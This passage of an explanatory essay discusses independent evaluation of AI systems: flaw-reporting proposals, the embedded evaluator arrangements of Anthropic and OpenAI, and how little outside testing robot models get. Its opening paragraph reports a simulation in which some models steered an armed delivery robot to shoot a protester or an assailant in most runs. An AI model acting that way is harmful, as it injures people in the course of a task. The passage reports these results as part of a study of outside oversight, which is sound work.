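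Outside testers also report successes. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) had models steer a simulated delivery robot that carried a gun. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs. In another scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone, and Kezin, hronir and Chua include this result in the summary at the top of the article.

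### Reports from users and evaluators on the inside

A user who finds a flaw in an AI system often has nowhere to report it, and the terms of service may forbid the testing that revealed it. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy modelled on how software companies handle security bugs. Testers would follow agreed rules and file a standard report that identifies the system and describes the flaw well enough for others to reproduce it. Developers would accept reports on a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. A shared system would send each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

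Developers often build on the same models and data, so a flaw found in one system may need to be reported to the developers of others. The ring attack worked against Go programs from several teams, and a warning sent only to KataGo's developers would have left the other teams' programs vulnerable.

Such reports cover the many settings where people use a system, but the people who write them can't see inside it. Two leading AI companies have recently taken nearly the opposite approach, giving selected outsiders a closer view. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. It wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four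 organisations, though the terms differ.

| Arrangement | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first level (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, second level | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Anthropic, third level (METR) | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Similar to the second level |
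| OpenAI (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, Goodfire) | An agreed scope for each organisation | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can redact passages in a few narrow categories. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

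The companies did not start from this position. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, cited two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. The facts a company most wants to keep from its rivals can be the ones an evaluator needs to judge a risk. Both companies also choose their own evaluators, which gives evaluators who hope to be invited back a reason to be lenient.

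Some protections against leaks could also make outside evaluators less effective. Reuters reported that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but it would also keep evaluators from learning how similar systems fail. METR now works with both companies, but Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the work of METR's team at the company.

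Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six outside evaluators can't audit a company like Anthropic and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents, though he would still rather have them there. His objection is strongest if the evaluators are supposed to check everything. Six people could do something more modest, such as compare the company's internal list of known failures with what outsiders have reported.

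Evaluators who work at the developer's office mostly see what happens there. They are well placed to notice a bad definition or an ignored warning, as in the Epic and Uber cases, but less likely to see how a robot handles an unfamiliar carpet.

Understanding Robots finds almost no independent evaluation of the best American robot models. Generalist's GEN-1.5, Dyna's DYNA-2 and Skild's S1 have all looked impressive in their makers' videos and blog posts, but the public has little other evidence about them. The main exception is π0.5, which Physical Intelligence released for anyone to run. Outsiders have since put mirrors in front of it, moved its camera and hidden its targets. Its weaknesses are therefore better documented than its rivals', but this doesn't show that the rivals have fewer.
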